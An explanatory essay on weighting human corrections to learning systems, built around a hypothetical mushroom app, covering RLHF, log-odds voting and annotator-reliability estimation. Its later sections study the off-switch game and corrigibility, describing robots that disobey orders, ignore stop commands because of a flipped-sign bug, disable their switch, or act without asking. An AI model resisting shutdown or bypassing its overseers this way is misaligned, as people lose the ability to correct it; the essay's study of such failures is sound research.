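# How learning systems should weigh corrections from people of differing expertise

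## What is a correction, and what can a learning system do with it?

People correct machine-learning systems in many ways. A radiologist changes a finding that a program suggested, a paid annotator marks one chatbot answer as better than another, and a customer tells a chatbot that it has the date wrong. A correction is any human input indicating that a model's output was wrong or should have been different, and an editor is the person who supplies it. Some editors are experts, most are not, and a few want the system to fail. Whoever runs a system that learns from corrections has to decide how much each one should count, based on what the editor did, how good the editor is and what the correction would change.

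A hypothetical phone app labels photos of mushrooms "edible" or "poisonous", and a professional mycologist and several hobbyists correct its labels. A user photographs a death cap (*Amanita phalloides*), which can kill, and the app labels it "edible". Two hobbyists agree with the app, but the mycologist changes the label to "poisonous".

Such an app is not a safe guide to what to eat. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a medical review, concludes that recognition apps are still too inaccurate for safe use, and the French agency ANSES has advised against eating mushrooms that only an app has identified. Ordinary users are not a reliable check either. In *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, a study of laypeople in Germany, participants recognised on average 2 of 12 local species and judged edibility correctly for 36%. The Atlas of Danish Fungi, a citizen-science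 project with more than 4,000 volunteers, has a real app similar to the imaginary one. The project has run an image recogniser since 2019, and *Automatic Fungi Recognition* (Picek, Šulc and colleagues, 2022) describes how its volunteers and experts check one another's identifications. The recogniser names species, and a notice in the app warns people not to use it for choosing what to eat.

### The forms a correction can take

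The bluntest form of correction is the override, in which the mycologist replaces the model's decision on this one photo. Because the imaginary app has only two possible outputs, rejecting one reveals the right answer. In an app that names species, rejecting a name would rule out only one candidate among hundreds. An override also omits the mycologist's reason. She may have noticed something in the photo, or she may have handled the mushroom and smelled it, in which case the model could not have avoided the mistake.

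A new label gives the model a training example that pairs an input, such as a photo, with an answer. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) classes this as observation-level feedback and gives the example of a radiologist who annotates X-ray scans. The radiologist doesn't need to know how the model works.

Suppose the app also writes a short warning under each verdict. An editor who sees two drafts can quickly pick the better one, but this only ranks them. It won't reveal whether both drafts leave out the deadly lookalike. If the editor rewrites the warning instead, the developers get an example of a good text and also learn that it is better than the original. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, use such pairs in the same training procedure as ordinary comparisons, with the improved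 version marked as the better one.

Advice about rules or features, such as "a pale cap should never make 'edible' more likely," covers many cases at once. Chen and colleagues' account of a similar rule shows that a developer can act on such advice in three ways. She can add or remove training photos until the data fit the rule. She can add a penalty for breaking the rule to the loss function, the quantity that training is meant to minimize. Or she can restrict the search to models that cannot break the rule. Experts rarely give advice in a form that fits any of these methods, so someone has to translate it into one.

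*LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) automates one such translation. The system shows the features that drove a prediction, and the user marks one of them as a good or bad sign. The system then collects or generates examples that contain the feature, labels them according to the user's mark, gives more weight to those that resemble the original case, and retrains the model. With simulated advice on image classifiers that had seen only two training examples, the method beat adding more labelled images, but the advantage shrank when the classifiers started with more examples. In a simulation on logs from a recommender of scientific papers, advice improved the recommendations, but not significantly more than a comparable number of extra labels did. Users did report a stronger sense of control.

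The last form is a statement in conversation. "No, that's a death cap, look at the sac at the base of the stem" contains a label, a feature and a reason. In a chatbot, the statement becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next reply, so it can change the rest of that conversation without changing the model for anybody else. To train the model on the statement, a developer has to translate it into a training signal. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) mentions a simple method, a sentiment classifier that maps each remark to −1, 0 or +1. It would record that the user was unhappy but lose the detail about the sac. The paper also discusses silence, which a developer may mistake for agreement. In the mushroom app, silence is very weak evidence of agreement, since most users couldn't have spotted the mistake.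 Optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes are not a fair sample of opinion either, because the people who cast them tend to feel strongly.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues compared how well six types of feedback taught models across ten simulated control tasks, such as making a jointed figure walk. Feedback that described whole groups of similar situations generally worked best, although demonstrations were better on at least one task. A program with access to the true reward generated all the feedback, so the experiment shows something about how much information each form can hold, but little about how well a tired hobbyist would supply it.

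### Reward models and RLHF

Each comparison conveys little, but comparisons matter because they are the usual data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people wrote. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that fits those choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices by giving the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B as the logistic function P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point and 88% when A leads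 by two.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, that raising every score by the same amount leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot show whether both answers were bad. They also describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next, but the basic formula has no term for any of this. Unless somebody changes the formula, a novice's comparison and an expert's comparison of the same two answers affect the scores equally.

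RLHF is now one of several methods developers use to train a language model after its initial training. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it alongside imitation of written answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Developers still rely on human judgement for qualities that no program can check, such as tone and style.

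The other forms of correction fit a close relative of the same formula. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each piece of feedback as a choice among options, including options that nobody displayed. A person who switches off a robot could have let it carry on, so switching it off amounts to a comparison between stopping now and whatever the robot was about to do. In their model the probability that a person chooses option c is

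P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)).

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for, the sum runs over all the options c′, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the two rewards differ by two points, a person with β = 1 picks the better option 88% of the time, a person with β = 0.5 picks it 73% of the time, and a person with β = 0 chooses at random. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still applies the formalism to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and the off switch.

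Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when the options are implicit, the system has to guess what they were, and a bad guess can make the inferred reward worse. For example, a hobbyist might tap "poisonous" because the app has no "don't know" button. The developers would see a choice of "poisonous" over "edible", but the hobbyist wanted a third option.

### The path of one correction

The mycologist's change to the death cap verdict starts as a log entry. A useful entry includes the photo, the app's original output, the new label, the editor's name and whether the app had asked for an opinion.

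The Danish atlas then checks a proposed identification by giving it a score from 1 to 100. The score depends partly on the claim itself (how rare the species is, whether it grows in that area, and whether it appears at that time of year) and partly on the user's record (how often their past proposals were right, overall and within that group of fungi). Agreement from other users raises the score on the same principles, and the label counts as approved by the community once the score reaches 80. iNaturalist, a much larger nature-recording platform, uses a simpler check. As Picek and colleagues describe it, an observation counts as research-grade once three independent users have verified it, whoever they are.

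If the correction passes, the app applies it to the case, and anyone who opens that photo now sees "poisonous". Many corrections have no further effect. For the model to learn, the developers must also store the correction and train on it. Keeping the editor's name attached lets them remove that editor's labels if they later find the editor unreliable. The Danish team planned to use verified images to improve the recogniser, and a newer model that they trained on the atlas's data made 46.75% fewer errors than the one in service. The volunteers' labels can't be credited with the whole gain, because the new model also had a different architecture and used information about habitat, substrate and month.

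After a model is retrained on a correction, someone in another forest who photographs another pale mushroom gets a different verdict from the one the old model would have given. Wrong corrections affect other people in the same way, and so do lazy ones. Picek and colleagues report that about 69% of identifications made with the recogniser and later approved were based on its top suggestion. Most of those suggestions were presumably right, but a user who just taps the first name on the list gives the model very little information it didn't already have.

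### Weight, scope and override right

Three separate decisions sit inside the question of how seriously to take an editor. Weight is how far one correction moves the system's belief or its training. Scope is how far the correction reaches: one case, one user, one topic or every user. An override right is permission to make a correction take effect. It's easy to assume that they rise and fall together, with the expert getting a lot of everything and the novice getting little. In the mushroom app they needn't:

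| Correction | Weight in training | Scope | Override right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mycologist relabels the death cap | High | Every user, after retraining | Yes, at once |
| A hobbyist with an excellent record on boletes relabels a bolete | High for boletes, low elsewhere | Every user, after retraining | No, the old verdict stands until someone confirms the change |
| A user with an allergy marks a safe species as off limits | None | That user only | Yes, over his own results |
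| After a poisoning, the app's operator withdraws "edible" for a whole genus | None until the laboratory reports | Every user, at once | Yes |

The operator in the last row may know nothing about fungi. She has the right to decide because somebody has to be able to act before the facts are known. Giving her decision no weight in training keeps the system from learning a false belief about toxins from a precaution.

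The atlas separates weight from the right to override. A volunteer with a good track record moves the score further than one with a poor track record. Among people who had used the recogniser for more than ten records, the share of correct identifications ranged from 30% to 100%. But a small group of expert validators can approve or reject any identification regardless of the score. Designers must also choose whether experts earn this right through a credential (a degree or a job title) or through measured accuracy.

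Scope is probably the most neglected of the three. Lee and colleagues give an example of how it can go wrong. A reader of papers on language technology marks the term "BERT", the name of a language model, as interesting. If the system applied that advice everywhere, it would also bring in biology papers about a gene called BERT. The reader was right and deserved full weight, so the system's only mistake would be applying the advice too broadly.

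### Why editors disagree

When the mycologist and a hobbyist give different answers, one of them may be mistaken. The yellow tricholoma (*Tricholoma equestre*) has a similar-looking inedible relative, *T. sulphureum*. A hobbyist who confuses the two has misidentified the mushroom, and a laboratory can determine which species it is.

Other disagreements would remain after any laboratory test. Nieminen and Mustonen (2020), in *Toxic Potential of Traditionally Consumed Mushroom Species*, note that Finns commonly eat the milk cap *Lactarius rufus* and harvest it for sale, while North American sources class it as poisonous. Finnish guides recommend boiling most milk caps first. A Finnish picker and an American picker could agree on every chemical fact about this mushroom and still want the app to label it differently, because they differ over how much preparation and risk the word "edible" allows.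 Averaging their corrections into "50% edible" would help neither picker. The app might serve both by limiting each correction to its own region, with one verdict for Finland and another for North America.

The yellow tricholoma is a harder case because it involves both facts and values. People ate it in much of Europe until reports from France and Poland in the 2000s linked large repeated meals to severe muscle damage and three deaths. A Finnish field guide soon advised against eating it. A later Polish study found no harm to healthy people who ate reasonable amounts, and nobody has isolated a toxin. Whether the mushroom damages muscle is an unsettled factual question. What an app should display in the meantime depends on how its makers weigh a lost meal against a small chance of a death.

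Accuracy can be measured only where there is a fact to be right about. The species in a photo is a fact, but the label "edible" often also reflects a policy, which is sometimes written down. *FungiTastic* (2024), a dataset for training mushroom recognisers, labels every non-edible species "poisonous" because non-edible species can also cause serious health problems. That caution is defensible, but an editor who relabels a tough, harmless bracket fungus "not poisonous" would be marked wrong, and her track record would suffer because of a disagreement about policy. It is safer to ask editors for the species and its known toxins, score them on those answers, and use an explicit rule, open to debate, to decide whether to label the species edible.

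Some editors give false labels on purpose, rather than by mistake or because their values differ. Someone may label death caps "edible" as a prank, or to ruin a competitor's app. A single such label looks the same as an honest mistake. Giving false feedback to change what a model learns is called feedback poisoning. Jeon and colleagues' formula, in its usual form, accounts only for honest mistakes. It uses a lower β for a careless editor, but β cannot go below zero, where choices are random. A saboteur picks the worse option on purpose, which would require a negative β. The Finnish and American pickers would need two different reward functions.

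## How much should a correction count when the editor's accuracy is known?

Suppose the operator of the mushroom app knows that the mycologist gets 90% of photos right and each hobbyist 60%, and that everyone answers without seeing the others' answers. Real operators have to estimate these accuracies, but when they are known exactly, there is a single best way to combine the corrections, and it takes only a few lines to derive.

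### The log-odds rule

Start with the odds that the mushroom is poisonous, meaning the probability of "poisonous" divided by the probability of "edible". An editor with accuracy p will answer "poisonous" with probability p if the mushroom is poisonous, and with probability 1 − p if it's edible. By Bayes' rule, a "poisonous" from this editor multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), and an "edible" divides them by the same amount. When editors make their mistakes independently, each one contributes a factor like this. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote adds or subtracts a weight of

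w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The app should pick "poisonous" if the total is above zero. If one answer was more likely before anyone voted, the app should add the logarithm of the starting odds of "poisonous" to the total, like one more vote.

Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no way of combining independent votes on a yes/no question is right more often than a vote weighted according to each voter's accuracy. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) recounts their result and notes that statisticians call the same rule naive Bayes. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, also derived a weighted vote for independent voters, assuming both answers were equally likely beforehand.

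| Editor's accuracy | Weight | Agreeing hobbyists (60%) needed to outvote this editor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 3 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 6 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 12 |

An editor who is right 50% of the time does no better than chance and gets zero weight. Below 50%, the weight is negative. Someone who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20, so when he labels a mushroom "edible", that is as strong a sign that it is poisonous as the mycologist labelling it "poisonous". Few operators would be comfortable relying on this, because someone who is wrong that often has probably confused the two buttons and could correct the mistake at any time. The weight also grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, so an editor with a perfect record on twenty photos would get infinite weight if the operator took the record at face value. *On the probability of the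 Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021), a mathematical study of majority voting, sets the optimal weights aside in part of its analysis because they can cause trouble in real situations.

The same study shows why weights help with an example of five voters: two experts who are right 90% of the time and three novices who are right 60% of the time. If all five votes count equally, the majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than relying on one expert alone. With sensible weights, the experts decide the outcome when they agree, the novices decide it when the experts split, and the group is right 92.7% of the time.

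*Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) finds that with only two editors, the optimal rule is to follow the more accurate one. A lone hobbyist can therefore never overrule the mycologist, but his verdict does change how much confidence the app should assign to hers. Starting from even odds, her verdict is 90% likely to be right on its own, 93% if he agrees and 86% if he disagrees.

A single accuracy figure can also hide that an editor is more reliable when she gives one answer than when she gives another. A very cautious mycologist who calls anything doubtful poisonous might catch 99% of the poisonous mushrooms but recognise only 81% of the edible ones. On an even mix, she is right 90% of the time. But her "poisonous" has a weight of only ln(0.99/0.19) = 1.65, because she also says it of many edible mushrooms, while her "edible" has a weight of ln(0.81/0.01) = 4.39, because she rarely says it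 of a poisonous one.

### What the app should believe and what it should tell people

The app's own prediction enters the same sum. If the app assigns a 95% probability to the death cap being edible, the sum starts at 2.94 in favor of "edible". The mycologist's objection subtracts 2.20 and leaves about 0.75, which corresponds to a probability of 68%. If two hobbyists agree with her, the total falls just below zero and the probability drops to 48%.

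The calculation can leave the app disagreeing with an expert who is right. It also depends on the app's 95% being accurate, meaning that photos it scores at 95% are edible 95% of the time. If the true figure is 80%, the mycologist's objection alone lowers the probability of "edible" to 31%.

Even an app whose scores are right on average can be badly wrong about an unusual photo. *Incorporating Experts' Judgment into Machine Learning Models* (Park, Megahed and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in a model that predicted whether a company would win an IT contract at a given price. Experienced salesmen expected higher prices to lower the chance of winning. The model was more than 90% accurate on deals outside its training data, and its predicted chance of winning fell as the price rose. But at prices beyond any in the historical deals, the predictions became erratic or even rose with price.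 The researchers trained another network to estimate how well the training data represented each new case, and gave the experts' judgment more weight the less familiar the case was.

The blended predictions came much closer to the experts' judgment and lost little accuracy. This supports the principle less than it seems to, because the method pulls predictions towards the experts by design, and the researchers' new metric is partly a measure of closeness to them. The result also can't show that the salesmen were right about very high prices. Still, the principle fits the log-odds sum well. If the app has never seen a mushroom like this one, its prediction should count for far less than 2.94.

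Even if the 68% is correct, the app shouldn't tell someone to eat a mushroom that has a 32% chance of being a death cap. The log-odds rule finds the likelier answer, but deciding what to do also depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. If a good meal has value G and a poisoning does harm L, eating makes sense only when the odds of "edible" exceed L/G. Suppose a fatal poisoning is a thousand times as bad as a good meal is good (most people would choose a far larger number). The probability of "edible" then needs to be about 99.9%, so the app shouldn't have recommended the mushroom even at 95%, before anyone objected. After the mycologist's objection, reaching 99.9% would take three more mycologists of her accuracy, or sixteen hobbyists, all independently voting "edible".

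*A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) builds the decision maker's preferences into the voting rule. Depending on those preferences and the advisers' competence, the best procedure may be to take a simple majority vote, follow the best expert, or use a biased vote in which one answer needs a much larger margin than the other. A mushroom app should use a biased vote because calling a poisonous mushroom edible is much worse than the opposite mistake.

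A system should therefore sometimes follow a correction that, by its own estimate, is probably wrong. Suppose a mushroom's lookalike causes only a night of vomiting, which a user considers fifteen times as bad as a good meal is good. The app should recommend the mushroom only if the probability that it's edible is at least 93.75%. At 95%, the app recommends it. If one hobbyist then objects and the probability falls to 92.7%, the app should withdraw its recommendation, even though the hobbyist is still more than 90% likely to be mistaken.

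### Editors who share their mistakes

Six hobbyists can outvote the mycologist only if their mistakes are independent, and real hobbyists' mistakes often aren't. They own the same field guide and learned from the same forum, and many of them tap the first name the app suggests. Lundberg (2017) mentions shared information, culture and ideology as reasons people's errors are correlated. A large crowd can tolerate some correlation if the average correlation between its members shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows. If errors can depend on one another in any way, even an infinitely large group may still be wrong.

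There is a simple formula for averages. Suppose n people each estimate some quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For independent people it would be σ² divided by their number, so the group is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. Ten hobbyists with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 10/3.7, or about 2.7. As n grows, the figure approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation a thousand hobbyists would still be worth fewer than 3.4. If we multiply 2.7 by a hobbyist's weight of 0.41, all ten together have about half the weight of the mycologist.

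That multiplication is only a rough guide, because the formula describes averages and the app counts yes/no votes. With votes, it matters a lot why the hobbyists share errors. Suppose that on 30% of photos all ten hobbyists copy the same field guide, which is right 60% of the time, and on the rest they judge for themselves. The correlation between any two of them is then 0.3. If all ten vote "poisonous", they have most likely copied the guide, so their vote has a weight of 0.43, hardly more than one hobbyist's. But if they split eight to two, they can't all have copied it, and the six-vote margin has its full weight of 2.43. In this artificial setup, the eight-to-two split is better evidence than the unanimous vote. An operator who sees ten identical corrections should at least check that they came from ten separate judgments.

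The same caution applies to the app's own vote. If its developers trained it on the hobbyists' labels, it agrees with them partly because it learned from them.

### The off-switch game

A correction can be an order as well as evidence, and a sufficiently capable system might be able to ignore that order. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine has a reason to let a person stop it. The paper assumes that the machine's only goal is to do what is good for that person, but that the machine is unsure what that is.

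In the game, the machine moves first. It can act at once without asking the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the machine off. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the person, who is the editor here, judges it correctly with probability q. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the machine waits, it collects 10 when the action is good and the editor allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and the editor allows it by mistake. Waiting is therefore worth

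0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 4.

With an editor of accuracy q = 0.9, waiting is worth 5, compared with 2 for going ahead. With q = 0.55, waiting is worth only 1.5, so the machine does better by going ahead, even though the editor is right more often than chance. Waiting is better when q is above 0.6, which is the machine's own chance of being right if it acts. With equal stakes on both sides, this is the two-voter case again, and the best policy is to follow whoever is more accurate.

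The machine can defer without acting against its beliefs. If an editor with q = 0.9 presses the switch, the probability that the action was good falls from 60% to 14%, so a machine that updates properly now agrees with her. If an editor with q = 0.55 presses it, the probability falls only to 55%. The game gives the machine no reason to obey him, because his press is too weak as evidence to change the decision.

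Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general result. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, for the same reason that free information can't hurt a rational decision maker on average. Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. A machine that is certain of the action's value should wait only for a person who never errs. Even if the machine in the example were 99% sure that the action is good, it would wait only for an editor who is right more than 99% of the time, and the mycologist wouldn't qualify.

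For people who do err, the researchers assume that mistakes are commonest when little is at stake. They also assume that the machine's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting, compared with the best alternative, is then

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the machine is very unsure and the person responds to the action's real value, but not when the machine has good reason to be confident and the person would overrule it more or less at random. Their example is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool without an adult. The car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge driving, so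 an off switch in front of the child seat would be a bad idea. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

Making the machine extremely unsure would lead it to always ask, but would also make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine's usefulness fell once its uncertainty exceeded what the evidence justified, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. They also point to a gap in the model, which treats the person's decision as the machine's only source of information. With another source, the machine might do better to disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide.

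### Should the system just obey?

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue against building systems that always do as they're told, even though such systems would be simpler. A self-driving car should hand over control when its owner thinks it's going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. The researchers prove that a robot does at least as well on average as one that follows every order if it has a correct model, works out the person's preferences from all the orders so far and acts on its best estimate. The two robots do equally well only if the person never gives a bad order.

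In the simulations, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of ten actions. Each action's value depends on ten features, which the person cares about to different degrees. As the robot learns those priorities, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are actually best. A person who makes more mistakes can eventually gain more from such a robot, though the robot takes longer to learn from worse orders. In the mushroom app, this would mean using a hobbyist's previous corrections to overrule one he got wrong.

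The proof depends on the robot having the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues also tested a wrong model by removing some of its features, so that the robot couldn't represent part of what the person cared about. The robot then disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features did much less damage. It made the robot more obedient than necessary, but the robot still did better than a blindly obedient one.

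The app could make an equivalent mistake if it tracked toxins and taste but had no concept of a protected species. Suppose a forest ranger keeps marking a tasty, harmless mushroom "do not pick" because it is protected. The app's model contains no good reason for this, so the app treats her as careless and learns to ignore her. The better it gets at inferring people's preferences from toxins and taste alone, the more confidently it will overrule her.

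The system can also misjudge the editor's accuracy. In the off-switch example, suppose the editor's q is 0.9 but the system takes it to be 0.55. The system acts at once and gets 2, when deferring would have been worth 5. If it instead takes an editor at 0.55 to be at 0.9, it defers and loses only 0.5. This difference favours deferring when in doubt, as long as the editor isn't working against the system. Deferring to a saboteur with q = 0.1 would be worth −3.

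Milli and colleagues conclude that systems should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. They propose a test that a robot could run on its own model of a person's preferences. The robot obeys every order for a trial period (ten orders, in their simulation). For each order, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether it would then have chosen the same action. If the model is adequate, the robot's choice should nearly always match the order. If the two often differ, the model is missing something and the robot stays obedient. In the simulations, this test protected robots from the effects of missing features and did not make the other robots perform worse in the long run.

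Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, doubts that a system can be relied on to catch its own errors in this way. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In it, a machine tries to serve a person whose goals it has to infer.) Suppose a software fault makes the robot treat a good action and a bad one as the same. The person orders the good one throughout the trial period. As far as the robot can tell, it predicts every order perfectly, so it passes its own test and then performs the bad action forever. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would never shut down after the trial.

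Carey's main example is a sign error. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A safe action is worth 1. One robot in ten has a bug that turns the −50 into +54. This robot takes the risky action whatever the person says, because both of the values it considers possible, 2 and 54, are above 1. It treats the person's orders as evidence and isn't overconfident about which value is true, but it can't learn from any order that the real options are 2 and −50. The −50 outcome happens in 5% of games and lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5, which is more than all the other games can add to it. Giving the person a stop command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to follow that either.

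When Carey instead hard-codes the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action, shut the robot down if it disobeys, and gain 0.9 on average. This works only as long as the faulty robot can't avoid situations in which the command is available. Rewarding the robot for shutting down creates another problem, because a large enough reward will make it shut down when nothing is wrong. Carey would like a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system, including its reward function and prior beliefs, contains serious mistakes. He leaves open how to keep the rest of the system from working around the module.

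This seems to be the right reply to Milli and colleagues, at least for the command to stop. An off switch exists for cases where the system's model is wrong, and in those cases its estimate of whether to obey is least reliable.

### Later answers

Later work has mostly found more ways for the deference result to fail. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (a post by Freedman and Gleave) examines three assumptions of the original game: it lasts one round, the person is rational, and asking carries no penalty. In a longer game, a machine that lets itself be shut down also loses every future chance to learn and be useful. In the simple example with q = 0.9, waiting is worth 3 more than acting, so a machine that counts interrupting the editor as a loss of more than 3 will stop asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more basic reasons why a machine might not defer. It might not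 value learning, or it might not be certain that it would learn the person's actual preferences.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the person perfectly rational and the goals shared, and deference still breaks down, because the two sides see different facts. In their example a user wants to delete some files and an assistant has code for the job. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

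| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code she is approving. Her best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which is worth 1.75. So the best joint policy sometimes bypasses a user who makes no mistakes. If the assistant can tell her which code it has, she can approve exactly the two good combinations, which raises the average to 2, and the assistant can safely ask every time. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can pass on everything it has seen, the other can make all the decisions. Partial fixes are less dependable. In some of their examples, giving the human more information or allowing only a little communication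 made the best policy less deferential.

This is a reason for the mushroom app to show the mycologist all the information it used to reach its verdict, such as location, date and habitat. She may have held the mushroom, but the app may have a record of what grew at that spot last year.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) sets out what is needed for obedience to protect people. The system must shut down when told to. The person must tell it to shut down whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and the system must not prevent this by hiding or distorting what she sees. Stopping must also be harmless on average, which rules out a system that has made itself indispensable. Together, these conditions guarantee that the person is no worse off in expectation than some neutral baseline. Obedience is the only condition an engineer can simply program. If a mycologist has stopped checking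 an app's verdicts, she doesn't control it in any useful sense, even if it obeys her every command.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five separate goals, including deference, keeping the off switch available and doing the task. It ranks them so strictly that no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. The paper proves a limit on how often such an agent would violate its safety goals, even if it has learned each of them slightly wrong. The guarantee probably doesn't cover Carey's example, because a flipped sign is a large error.

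In September 2026, *The Veto Variable* still described deference in the off-switch game as depending on well-calibrated uncertainty and a reasonably rational human. It also discusses an alternative that it attributes to Christiano, in which training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown might make deference a stable disposition, so that the system wouldn't need to calculate each time whether obeying is worthwhile. Experiments are needed to show whether training does this.

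In the mushroom app, the stop command can bypass the log-odds sum. When the mycologist presses "withdraw this verdict", a few lines of separately tested code can remove "edible" from the screen, even if the app is 99.9% sure the mushroom is edible. Her correction then enters the sum with its usual weight of 2.20. The model may still rate the mushroom as probably edible, but no one will see that rating.

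## How can a system learn which editors to trust?

The log-odds rule needs each editor's accuracy, which the operator of the mushroom app usually doesn't know. She could count how often each editor was right if a laboratory had identified every mushroom, but then she would hardly need editors. She has only photos, each with several people's answers. In 1979 Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates everyone's accuracy from such answers alone. It works because people who are usually right tend to agree with one another more often than people who guess agree with anyone.

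### Scoring editors against one another

The Dawid–Skene method starts with a guess at every answer, such as the majority vote. It scores each editor by how often they match the guesses, turns the scores into weights, and guesses again from the weighted votes. It repeats these steps until the guesses stop changing.

Suppose editors A, B and C each label the same five photos 1 for "poisonous" or 0 for "edible". In this simple version, each editor has a single accuracy.

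| | Labels | Matches with majority | Estimated accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 0 0 1 | 4 of 5 | 5/7 | 0.92 |
| B | 1 1 0 0 0 | 5 of 5 | 6/7 | 1.79 |
| C | 0 1 1 0 0 | 3 of 5 | 4/7 | 0.29 |
| Majority | 1 1 0 0 0 | | | |

The accuracies include one imaginary success and one imaginary failure for each editor. Without them, B would have a perfect score and an infinite weight. B would outvote A and C together on a sixth photo, since their weights add up to only 1.2. Five photos are little evidence for giving B that much authority, especially as nobody has checked whether B was right about any of them.

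The weighted vote on the original five photos gives the same answers as before, so this version stops. The real method uses probabilities instead of firm guesses. With the weights above, the fifth photo, which only A called poisonous, has a 24% chance of being poisonous, so A gets some credit for it and B loses some. Rescoring everyone this way gives weights of 0.90, 1.30 and 0.19, so B still outvotes the other two, but more narrowly.

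The imaginary answers matter most for newcomers. With one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a new editor starts at 50% and has no weight. *E$^3$mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand emotions, instead assumes that its annotators' reliability follows a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 2, which has a mean of 0.83. A mushroom app that assumed 83% accuracy would give every new account a weight of 1.61. That assumption may be reasonable for hired and trained annotators, but it is risky where one person can easily open many accounts.

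Dawid and Skene's full version estimates a table of error rates for each editor, showing how often they give each possible answer for each true answer. The table can show that a cautious mycologist's "edible" is stronger evidence than her "poisonous". GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, estimates each item's difficulty as well as each editor's skill. It sets the probability of a right answer at 1/(1 + e^(−ab)), where a is the editor's skill and b is how easy the photo is. An editor with a skill of 1 gets an easy photo (b = 3) right 95% of the time and a hard one (b = 0.5) right 62% of the time. A mistake on the easy photo lowers the estimate of her skill much more than a mistake on the hard one.

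Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, tested several approaches on labels from real crowd workers. They fine-tuned a small language model on the labels and measured its accuracy on questions with known answers:

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Every label, editors ignored | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.9% | 91.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% |
| Toxic comments | 66.6% | 69.9% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
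| Film reviews | 86.7% | 88.6% | 88.2% | 89.3% |
| Emotions | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.3% | 61.5% |

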